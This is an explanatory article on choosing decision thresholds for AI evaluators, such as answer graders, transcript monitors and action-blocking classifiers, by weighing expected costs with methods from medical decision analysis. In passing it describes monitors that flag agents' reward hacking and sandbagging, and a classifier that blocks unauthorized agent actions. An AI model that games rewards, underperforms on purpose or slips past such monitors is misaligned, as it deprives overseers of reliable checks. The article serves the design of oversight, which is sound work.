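# Setting thresholds for AI evaluators by expected cost

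## What an evaluator's threshold decides

An AI evaluator is a model that grades, monitors or approves the output or actions of another AI system. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the usual reason for using one, which is that human grading is slow and expensive and the volume of material to grade keeps growing. People then attach a consequence to the evaluator's output, such as marking an answer wrong, sending a transcript to a human reviewer or blocking a command. The threshold is the point at which that consequence applies. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where doctors have faced the same problem for much longer, for example when they use a cancer risk score to decide whether to operate or wait.

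### Three kinds of evaluator

The most familiar kind grades answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. With each question came an answer written by another model and the verified correct answer, and the judge had to return a single verdict, correct or incorrect. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. (That figure probably flatters the judges, since the "true" label for 553 of the 600 items came from their own majority vote.)

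A second kind of evaluator scores transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, prompted models to score each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking (exploiting a task in a way its designers did not intend) or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR's researchers estimated that they had time to deal with false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs. At the threshold that produces this rate, their best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Petri, Anthropic's open-source toolbox of alignment tests, uses a similar model to score simulated conversations for misaligned behavior.

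The third kind is an autonomy gate, a rule that lets an agent's action through, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes this decision instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look dangerous or that the user did not authorize, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up old ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates to the user.

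The evaluator is meant to catch something different in each of the three cases: a wrong answer, a run with cheating in it, or a dangerous command. We call any of these an event. Flagging an event is a catch, letting one through is a miss, and flagging something harmless is a false alarm.

### Whether to use it, and when it acts

People who deploy an evaluator have two choices to make. Both end in a number, which is probably why they get mixed up.

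The acceptance cutoff is the level of measured performance that an evaluator must reach before anyone uses it. To apply it, a team compares the evaluator's outputs with trusted labels on a set of cases. UK AISI argues that the team has to do this for each specific task, because some studies find that model graders favor longer answers and answers from models of their own family. Most researchers skip this step. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language generation papers, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as judge explicitly checked it against human judgment.

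The decision threshold is the score at which the evaluator's output triggers an action, and it applies to every case the evaluator scores. For example, a team might require a kappa (a measure of agreement, defined below) of at least 0.6 against human labels before it trusts a monitor, and then send every transcript that scores 7 or more to a reviewer. The 0.6 is an acceptance cutoff and the 7 is a decision threshold. METR used its 5% limit to set a decision threshold. Anthropic made an acceptance decision in August 2026, when it turned auto mode on by default for most of its paying individual and team users.

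### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a monitor scores each of 10,000 agent actions from 0 to 10, and 100 of the actions are harmful. The numbers below are invented, though the middle row is close to what METR measured for sandbagging.

| Flag every action that scores | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| 5 or more | 80 | 20 | 495 | 9,405 |
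| 8 or more | 50 | 50 | 99 | 9,801 |

The base rate, which clinicians call prevalence, is the share of all cases that are events, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. It is the same in every row because moving the threshold doesn't change the actions. Sensitivity is the share of events that the monitor flags, which in the middle row is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it lets through, which is 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%.

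All three rows describe the same monitor. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 catches 15 more harmful actions but adds 1,485 false alarms, or 99 for each additional catch. Raising it from 5 to 8 removes 396 false alarms but lets 30 more harmful actions through. Whether either change is an improvement depends on how much harm the missed actions and false alarms cause, which the counts don't show. A threshold of 3 looks good if the harmful action is deleting a company's production database and a false alarm takes ten seconds to review, but terrible if every flag stops a long job overnight.

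The base rate matters more than people tend to expect. In the middle row, the monitor raises 575 flags and only 80 are real, so a reviewer opens about seven for each harmful action found. If half of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 4,000 catches and 250 false alarms, and 94% of the flags would be real. Test sets are often closer to this even split. METR's manually reviewed transcripts include 1,676 with some behavior of interest and 1,014 benign ones, and METR warns against inferring a base rate from the labels. Accuracy doesn't help with rare events either, because a monitor that never flags anything would be correct on about 99% of the original 10,000 actions, a higher accuracy than in any of the three rows.

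The table also shows that the two choices are not fully independent. An acceptance cutoff stated in sensitivity or specificity means little until someone has fixed the decision threshold. A team that wants "at least 75% sensitivity" would accept this monitor at a threshold of 5 and reject it at 8. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows the same thing with real patients, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. With a threshold at 6% risk, ADNEX has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%; with a threshold at 50%, it has 76% and 90%. The paper concludes that a risk model has no single sensitivity, and it treats validating a model and setting its threshold as separate tasks.

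### Four measures of an evaluator

AUC avoids this dependence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half. METR's best monitor reached 0.96 on reward hacking, which means a random cheating run will score higher than a random benign run about 96% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC covers all thresholds at once, so it is a natural way to compare monitors, but a high AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a team will get at the threshold it uses.

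Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 women a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 of them should have it. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but makes every stated risk wrong. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that studies of medical machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. METR had a version of this problem with its monitors, which rarely gave scores between the two ends of the scale. Moving such a monitor's threshold from 3 to 8 would change very little, because few cases score in between.

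Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general form:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the correct labels are treated as the second rater, the middle row of the table has 94.9% agreement. But two raters who flagged 5.75% and 1% of cases at random would agree on 93.4%, so kappa is only 0.22. If half of the actions were harmful, the same monitor would have a kappa of 0.75. This also happens with human raters. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a psychiatric care study, raters agreed 97% of the time on one item but had a kappa of 0.027,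 because nearly all the ratings were the same.

The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing model judges, partly because it does not depend on the base rate. The top row of the table scores 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75, and the middle row scores 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. The index rates them equally, although the reviewers get 1,980 false alarms in the top row and 495 in the middle row.

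### Judges that return only a verdict

Many evaluators print only "safe" or "unsafe", but they still have a threshold, because a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next before it prints one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recovers a score from these probabilities by adding up the probability of all the tokens that mean yes and dividing by the total for yes and no together. The printed verdict reduces that score to one bit. If the software always prints the more likely word, the threshold is 0.5, though quite possibly nobody on the team chose it.

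A threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "block" has no fixed meaning, because the evaluator's prompt changes that probability. An instruction to block when in doubt should raise it in most cases, which has much the same effect as keeping the old prompt and lowering the threshold. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for yes-or-no judgments, describes a rater by two separate properties, its ability to tell events from harmless cases and its criterion, which is the amount of evidence it needs before it rejects something. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to AI overseers. When a judge returns only a verdict, its prompt sets the criterion, whether or not the prompt's author intended that.

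The best evidence for this comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), which had five judges assess records of agent behavior under a strict and a lenient version of a written safety policy. Both versions covered the same risks, but the lenient one replaced "must not" with "should avoid" and "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe. A higher threshold would produce this one-way shift, whereas mere confusion about the new wording would have changed verdicts in both directions. The study deliberately oversampled ambiguous cases, so the share of changed verdicts would probably be lower on ordinary material. A lenient policy also changes which cases *ought* to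 count as unsafe, so these changes are mostly not errors.

Accidental shifts in the threshold are more worrying. Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its content, for instance by moving the exceptions to the front. For one judge, this changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise of repeated runs, although the strongest model they tested showed no such excess. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found something similar in their graders. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the graders' mistakes were misses, meaning wrong answers marked as correct. With a long, detailed prompt, that share fell to 52.4%, but accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

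Anthropic uses the effect on purpose. Its classifier first runs with a final instruction to err on the side of blocking. If that first pass flags an action, the classifier runs again on the same input with a different final instruction, this time asking for careful reasoning, which removes most of the false alarms and lets a few more dangerous actions through. (The reasoning itself presumably helps as well, so the gain is not purely a matter of the threshold.)

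Asking a judge how confident it is may not produce a useful score. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests judges that decide whether a phone-operating agent completed its task, and these judges reported high confidence in 95% to 100% of their verdicts. Counting votes from six judging methods worked better. When a pass required three votes, 93.3% of the successful runs passed, and 90.0% of the runs that passed had succeeded. When it required five, the figures were 67.4% and 95.1%. As in the table, the stricter threshold lets fewer failures through but rejects more good work.

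### Four rules for choosing

Someone still has to pick the number, and there are four main rules for doing it.

The first is a standard cutoff, a value that a field has used for so long that nobody has to defend it, such as a kappa of 0.6, a probability of 0.5, or the maximum of the Youden index. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how well observers agree about shoulder fractures, grades its kappas on a well-known scale that labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but acknowledges that the categories are arbitrary.

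Clinical researchers developed an alternative that starts from a harm–benefit ratio, the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one catch. Wynants and colleagues calculate that if finding one ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, surgeons should operate when the risk of cancer is about 6% or higher.

With a fixed error limit, the team instead chooses an acceptable error rate first, then looks for a threshold that stays within it. METR's 5% is a simple example. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a more formal version. Human-labeled cases determine how uncertain a judge may be before it must abstain, so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the verdicts it gives stays below a chosen level.

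The last rule, parity with a human reviewer, requires an evaluator to do at least as well as the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, before making auto mode the default, the company spent months testing whether the classifier was "as safe or safer than an average user" clicking through permission prompts.

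## The case for standard cutoffs

A standard cutoff is most useful when the people who would otherwise choose the threshold have a stake in the result. For the monitor in the table above, lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 adds about 13 false alarms for each extra catch, and lowering it from 5 to 3 adds 99. A company that sells this monitor can justify any of the three thresholds by changing the value it assigns to a catch. If a catch is worth 10 false alarms, the best threshold is 8. At 50 false alarms it is 5, and at 150 it is 3. All three values sound plausible and a customer would struggle to prove any of them wrong, but a company that has to use the standard cutoff can't choose its threshold this way.

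Standard cutoffs are also set before the test. A team that measures a kappa of 0.58 and then argues that 0.55 is enough for its purposes won't persuade many people, even if it is right. The team could write down its costs before the test, but outsiders would have to check that it did, which they don't have to do for a cutoff from the 1970s.

Standard cutoffs also let people avoid an argument about error costs that they may be unable to settle. A hospital can ask surgeons and patients how they weigh an unnecessary operation against a missed cancer. The harm from a missed act of sabotage by an AI agent is much harder to estimate because there are few cases to learn from. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) quotes statisticians who recommended the Youden index as "easiest to apply" because it requires neither base rates nor error costs, though Smits disagrees for reasons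 given below.

Finally, a shared measure lets readers compare evaluators. Collot and colleagues argue for a single number rather than separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, because one evaluator can score higher than another on one and lower on the other.

These arguments hold even if the standard cutoff is not the correct one. The side of the road a country drives on is also arbitrary, but it works because everyone there makes the same choice.

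### Where the numbers come from

The kappa scale is fairly close to a shared convention. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) labels a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". A team that requires a kappa above 0.6 is asking for at least "substantial" agreement.

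The paper is mostly about statistical methods, and the scale takes up only a few lines. Landis and Koch wanted "consistent nomenclature" for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans read the same patient records and sorted the patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on their scale. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", though useful as benchmarks for this example. They offered the labels as descriptions and did not suggest using them to accept or reject raters.

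The origin of the labels for AUC is less clear. Shang, Robinson and Wulff, in *An Overview of the Assessment of Logistic Regression Models*, reproduce the usual version from a 2013 textbook by Hosmer and colleagues. It calls an AUC below 0.7 poor, 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 excellent and anything higher outstanding. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) found that published AUCs cluster just above these cutoffs. They report that the cutoffs have no clear origin and attribute them to a preference for round numbers.

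Researchers don't agree on which words should describe a given AUC. White and colleagues quote three published scales. An AUC of 0.85 is "excellent" on one and "good" on the other two, while 0.65 is "poor" on one and "acceptable" on another. *Determining the quality of life-aged care consumer threshold*, a clinical study from June 2026, uses another version, in which 0.70 to 0.79 is "fair" and 0.51 to 0.69 is "poor". METR's best monitor, with an AUC of 0.96, would get the top label on the textbook scale and a favorable one on all the others. But a company with a weaker monitor could choose the scale that gives it the most favorable label, which a convention is supposed to prevent.

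A probability threshold of 0.5 means choosing the likelier label. W. J. Youden proposed the Youden index in the journal *Cancer* in 1950 as a way to rate diagnostic tests. He correctly wrote that it doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the sick and healthy groups. His other claim, that it treats false positives as just as undesirable as false negatives, holds only in a special case, as we show below.

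### Two conventions in recent evaluator work

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, based their acceptance test for judges largely on conventions. They had 54 models score 1,994 answers against reference answers. Three human experts, who had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot, scored the same answers. To pass the first stage, a model's scores had to correlate with the average human score at 0.80 or higher. Han and colleagues took this threshold from a published scale on which such correlations count as "very strong". Thirty-six models passed, four of them with correlations below 0.81.

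Correlation can't detect a judge that is consistently too harsh, because it only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points lower than humans on a 0-to-1 scale. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores, but a kappa of only 0.45.

Their second stage therefore uses kappa. The human experts had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and a model counted as "human-like" if its own kappa was within one standard deviation of that average. Of the models that passed the first stage, 23 met this standard. Another four had kappas above that range, and Han and colleagues put all 27 in their top tier.

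This seems better than requiring a kappa of 0.6 everywhere, since 0.6 is unimpressive on a task where experts reach 0.8 and very good on one where they reach 0.5. The choice of one standard deviation is still a convention, but Han and colleagues report what happens with other choices. At half a standard deviation the top tier shrinks to 18 models, and at 1.96 it grows to 33. The standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of experts, so replacing a single expert could move the cutoff quite a bit.

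The default threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice, as *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) shows. This benchmark of 21,640 samples in English and seven Southeast Asian languages tests safeguard models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or harmful. Tasawong and colleagues scored each model using its probabilities for the words "safe" and "unsafe". For three of the models, they varied the threshold and measured F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. For two models trained as safeguards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. A team that tested them only at 0.5 would have underestimated both. For Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model, the threshold hardly mattered, and the model tended to flag too much. The benchmark's main comparisons avoid the problem by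 using a measure that covers all thresholds.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 0.1 is the right threshold for safeguards. F1 is another convention, and it implies a threshold of its own:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{catches}}{\text{flags} + \text{events}}$$

Flagging one more case, which has probability $p$ of being an event, adds $2p$ on average to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. With calibrated scores, F1 therefore peaks at a threshold equal to half its maximum value. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and harmful items, flagging everything already gives an F1 of 0.67, so the best threshold can't be lower than about 0.33. Two of the benchmark's three parts are balanced like this. A peak near 0.1 suggests that the two safeguards' scores were too low for this material, which is a calibration problem. A team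 could fix this by recalibrating the scores or moving the threshold, but a team that trusted the default threshold wouldn't notice the problem.

### What accuracy and the Youden index assume

Smits points out that any threshold a team chooses, including a standard cutoff, is the best one for some ratio of error costs, whether or not the team had that ratio in mind. If the evaluator's scores are calibrated, the ratio is easy to work out for cutoffs that maximize accuracy or the Youden index.

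Suppose an action has probability $p$ of being harmful. Flagging it is correct with probability $p$, and letting it through is correct with probability $1-p$, so to maximize accuracy, the evaluator should flag the action when $p$ is above 0.5. Each catch adds one correct verdict and each false alarm removes one, so a team that maximizes accuracy is treating one false alarm as exactly canceling out one catch.

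For the Youden index, let $\pi$ be the base rate and $N$ the number of cases, so that there are $\pi N$ events and $(1-\pi)N$ harmless cases. One more catch raises sensitivity by $1/(\pi N)$. One more false alarm lowers specificity by $1/((1-\pi)N)$. Flagging a case that has probability $p$ of being an event raises the index, on average, if

$$\frac{p}{\pi N} > \frac{1-p}{(1-\pi)N}$$

which simplifies to $p > \pi$. The best threshold is the base rate. Dividing the gain from one catch by the loss from one false alarm gives the value of a catch, measured in false alarms:

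$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With a base rate of 50%, a catch is worth one false alarm, as it is when maximizing accuracy. It is worth four at 20%, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. The 99-to-1 ratio explains why two rows of the earlier table tied, since each extra catch came with exactly 99 extra false alarms.

Youden's index gives the same weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. When events are rare, a percentage point of specificity covers far more cases, so Youden's remark about equally undesirable errors holds for error rates but not for individual cases.

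Smits shows the consequences with two invented groups of 120 people. The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but 25% of the first group is ill and 75% of the second. Of three possible cutoffs, the Youden index selects the middle one for both groups. This amounts to counting a missed patient as three times as bad as a false alarm in the first group, but only a third as bad in the second. If the two errors are equally bad in both groups, the strictest cutoff is best for the first group and the middle one for the second. An oncologist who applied the index to lung cancer would have to count a missed case as worse in a woman than in a man, only because fewer women have the disease.

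The same thing can happen to a monitor. Suppose a team uses the Youden index to set its cutoff on a test set where half of the actions are harmful, then deploys the monitor where 1% are. If sensitivity and specificity at each cutoff stay the same, the index selects the same cutoff. But the implied value of catching a harmful action rises from one false alarm to 99, even though the team never chose to change it.

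*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reaches the same two thresholds in a different way, by examining when a measure can rank a wrong model above one that gives the true probabilities. Accuracy can do this unless the decision threshold is 0.5, and the Youden index can do it unless the threshold is the base rate. In a simulation with a clinically relevant threshold, the model with the true probabilities had an accuracy of 40.8%. Another model reached 73.7%, although its probabilities were worse overall than giving every patient the average risk.

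### When nobody acts on a single verdict

Conventions hold up much better when the evaluator only measures something. Collot and colleagues have this use in mind when they recommend the Youden index. A company runs several models on the same prompts, and a judge labels the responses so that the company can compare how often each model breaks a safety rule. If the true share of violations is $x$, the share that the judge reports is

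$$y = \text{sensitivity} \times x + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - x)$$

The difference between two models' reported shares equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's Youden index, so a judge with an index of 0.75 shrinks every difference by a quarter. This argument can leave out costs because a single wrong label does no harm except to make the comparison less clear.

The reported share can be far from the true base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the monitor from the earlier table flags 5.75% of actions with a threshold of 5, and 20.75% with a threshold of 3. A team that knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for $x$ and recover the 1% rate in both cases. But the estimate is noisier at the lower threshold, which produces many more false alarms, so the team would need about three times as many cases to estimate the rate equally precisely. The Youden index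 doesn't account for this difference, even though the team is only measuring the base rate.

Collot and colleagues also tested their recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models to compare. They selected judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which always ranks judges in the same order as the Youden index. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random from 0 to 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. Real candidates are presumably better and more alike, so the advantage may well be smaller.

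Conventions are reasonable in other situations too. When a benchmark counts every wrongly graded answer equally, a catch is worth one false alarm, so it makes sense to maximize accuracy. Smits defends the Youden index for some screening programs, where the disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. Accepting many false alarms for each catch may be about right in those programs. Smits also argues that researchers don't need a cutoff early in a test's development, before anyone knows the base rate or the consequences of errors, and can compare tests by AUC instead.

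One of Collot and colleagues' own examples shows that the choice of judge matters more for some purposes than for others. Two judges labeled 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and judge B caught 47 with 69 false alarms. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but Collot and colleagues consider A the correct choice, and A scores higher on balanced accuracy. For comparing models with violation rates near 8%, the choice hardly matters, because B's lower noise almost makes up for its lower Youden index.

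The choice between judges A and B would matter a lot if the company suspended a user's account after every flag. Judge A makes 16 more catches than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch, so the company should prefer A only if it thinks a catch is worth more than four false alarms. Choosing by accuracy amounts to valuing a catch at one false alarm, and choosing by the Youden index amounts to valuing it at eleven.

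## The case for deriving the threshold from harms and benefits

The alternative is to decide what a catch is worth and calculate the threshold from that. Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, set out the method in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. They considered a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. The treatment helps people who have the disease and harms people who don't. The doctor should hold off if the disease is very unlikely and treat if it is nearly certain. The two choices are equally good at some probability in between, and Pauker and Kassirer showed how to calculate it.

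In the same issue, McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) discussed where to put the cutoff on a test that gives a continuous score, and concluded that the choice depends on whether the doctor cares about harm to health, financial costs or the information in the result.

Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi's 1999 commentary, *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, lists what Pauker and Kassirer assumed. The patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor has to decide whether to treat while the diagnosis is still uncertain. The benefit of treating the sick and the harm of treating the healthy must also be measured in the same units, such as deaths, years of life or dollars. Only the ratio of benefit to harm matters.

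### From indifference to a formula

Suppose a case has probability $p$ of being an event, and someone has to choose between acting on it (by operating, say, or blocking a command) and leaving it alone. Acting produces a catch with probability $p$ and a false alarm with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is

$$p\,C_{\text{catch}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Leaving the case alone produces either a miss or a correct pass, with an expected cost of

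$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{pass}}$$

Acting is better when the first total is lower than the second. Moving the terms with $p$ to one side and the terms with $1-p$ to the other gives

$$p\,(C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{catch}}) > (1-p)\,(C_{\text{false alarm}} - C_{\text{pass}})$$

The bracket on the left is the benefit of a catch, $B$, which is how much better things go if someone acts on an event than if nobody does. The bracket on the right is the harm of a false alarm, $H$. At the threshold $t$ the two sides are equal, so $tB = (1-t)H$, and therefore

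$$t = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, or equivalently $H/(H+B)$, where $B$ is the benefit of a catch and $H$ is the harm of a false alarm. The threshold falls from 50% when $B$ equals $H$ to 1% when $B$ is 99 times $H$.

The threshold can also be above 50%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests models that decide whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the standard order or out of sequence. One set of results assumes that wrongly keeping a kidney in the standard order is twice as bad as wrongly offering it out of sequence. A kidney should then stay in the standard order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

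The formula includes neither the base rate nor the quality of the model. A better model gives more cases a probability close to 0 or 1, but the probability above which acting is expected to do more good than harm stays the same. The threshold that maximizes the Youden index, by contrast, changes with the base rate.

$B$ is easy to overestimate because it measures the difference that acting makes, which can be much smaller than the damage an event does. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only for patients whose heart attack risk is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug reduced the risk by a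 fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, if human reviewers recognize only half of the harmful actions that an AI monitor sends them, flagging a harmful action is worth half as much, and a low threshold should roughly double.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of running a test before deciding, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth doing only for patients in between, since for everyone else the result wouldn't justify a different decision. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. An AI evaluator is a test in this sense, and the rule given below for when to use one follows from the same reasoning.

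### Ovarian tumors

Wynants and colleagues apply the formula to ADNEX, their ovarian tumor model. They measure cost as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. Their estimate is 95 for a missed cancer, because of the delay and because the woman may end up with a general surgeon instead of a specialist. It is 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 5 for an unnecessary operation, which can cause blood clots or injure the bowel. A benign tumor left alone costs nothing. The benefit of a catch is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of a false alarm is 5:

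$$t = \frac{5}{5+80} \approx 0.06$$

This is where the figure of 16 unnecessary operations per cancer comes from, since 80 is 16 times 5.

Their data make it possible to check how much the choice of threshold matters. In the dataset, 41% of the tumors were malignant, so a group of 1,000 similar women would include 410 with cancer and 590 without. Applying ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity at each threshold, and adding up the four kinds of cost, gives these totals:

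| Surgeons operate on | Cancers missed | Unnecessary operations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a risk of 6% or more | 8 | 230 | 7,960 |
| Women with a risk of 31% or more | 49 | 89 | 10,530 |
| Women with a risk of 50% or more | 98 | 59 | 14,320 |
| Everyone | 0 | 590 | 9,100 |
| No one | 410 | 0 | 38,950 |

The costs are percentages, so dividing a total by 100 gives the number of women who die or become severely ill. With the threshold at 6%, that number is about 80 of the 1,000. If the surgeons had no model and operated on everyone, it would be 91.

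The 31% threshold minimizes misclassification in this dataset, with 138 errors per 1,000 women compared with 238 at the 6% threshold. But at 31%, about 105 of the 1,000 women die or become severely ill, 14 more than if the surgeons had ignored the model and operated on everyone. At the default threshold of 50%, the number rises to 143. This happens even though ADNEX, according to Wynants and colleagues, is exceptionally good at separating malignant from benign tumors compared with most published risk models.

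Compared with operating on everyone, the accuracy-maximizing threshold avoids about 500 unnecessary operations but misses 49 cancers, or about one cancer for every ten operations avoided. That makes it the worse choice if missing a cancer is 16 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, but it would be the better choice if the ratio were eight. The ratio of 16 is Wynants and colleagues' own estimate and could be off. The case for the 6% threshold depends less on this estimate, because that threshold beats operating on everyone unless the ratio is above about 44. Both comparisons hold at the ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity, so sampling error doesn't change either conclusion.

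### Net benefit

A calculation like this needs four cost estimates, and researchers who are testing a new model often have none of them. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a method that needs only the dataset on which the researchers test the model. They used the fact that the formula also works backwards. A doctor who would operate at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at 9%, must think that finding one cancer justifies nine unnecessary operations. The threshold therefore contains the harm–benefit ratio, which is $t/(1-t)$, and the ratio is enough to put catches and false alarms on the same scale:

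$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{catches}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases. Net benefit is measured in catches per case, so a value of 0.07 is as good as seven catches per 100 cases with no false alarms.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare calculating net benefit to working out a profit when income is in dollars and expenses are in euros. The harm–benefit ratio is the exchange rate. Their example is 100 men who might have aggressive prostate cancer, of whom 25 do. Doctors could biopsy all of them, or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker, which would find 22 of the cancers. Suppose finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies. Measured in cancers found per 100 men, the net benefit of a biopsy for everyone is 25 − 75/9 = 16.7. Using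 the marker gives 22 − 50/9 = 16.4, so the doctors should biopsy everyone. The marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses three cancers, which are worth 27 unnecessary biopsies at this exchange rate. If a cancer were worth only four, using the marker would have the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.3.

Ranking options by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by total cost. For ADNEX, if catching one cancer is worth 16 operations, the 6% threshold has a net benefit of 387 catches per 1,000 women, compared with 373 for operating on everyone. Each catch is worth 80 units of cost, so the difference of about 14 catches accounts for the whole gap between their total costs, which are 7,960 for the threshold and 9,100 for operating on everyone.

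The measure is much older than decision curve analysis. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, trace it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it the "utility of the method". Peirce also defined the Youden index before Youden did, calling it the "science of the method". He apparently distinguished how much a forecaster knows from how much good the forecasts do.

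### How to read a decision curve

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, normally alongside two other lines, one for acting on no cases and one for acting on all of them. The net benefit of acting on none is always zero. The line for acting on all cases starts at the base rate on the far left, where false alarms count for nothing. It falls as false alarms count for more, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate. The model is useful at the thresholds where its curve is above both lines.

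These are some points on the curve for ADNEX, calculated from the same sensitivities and specificities, in catches per 1,000 women. Operating on no one would score zero in every row.

| Threshold | Unnecessary operations worth one cancer | ADNEX | Operating on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 387 | 373 |
| 10% | 9 | 378 | 344 |
| 20% | 4 | 352 | 263 |
| 31% | 2.2 | 321 | 145 |
| 41% | 1.4 | 291 | 0 |
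| 50% | 1 | 253 | −180 |

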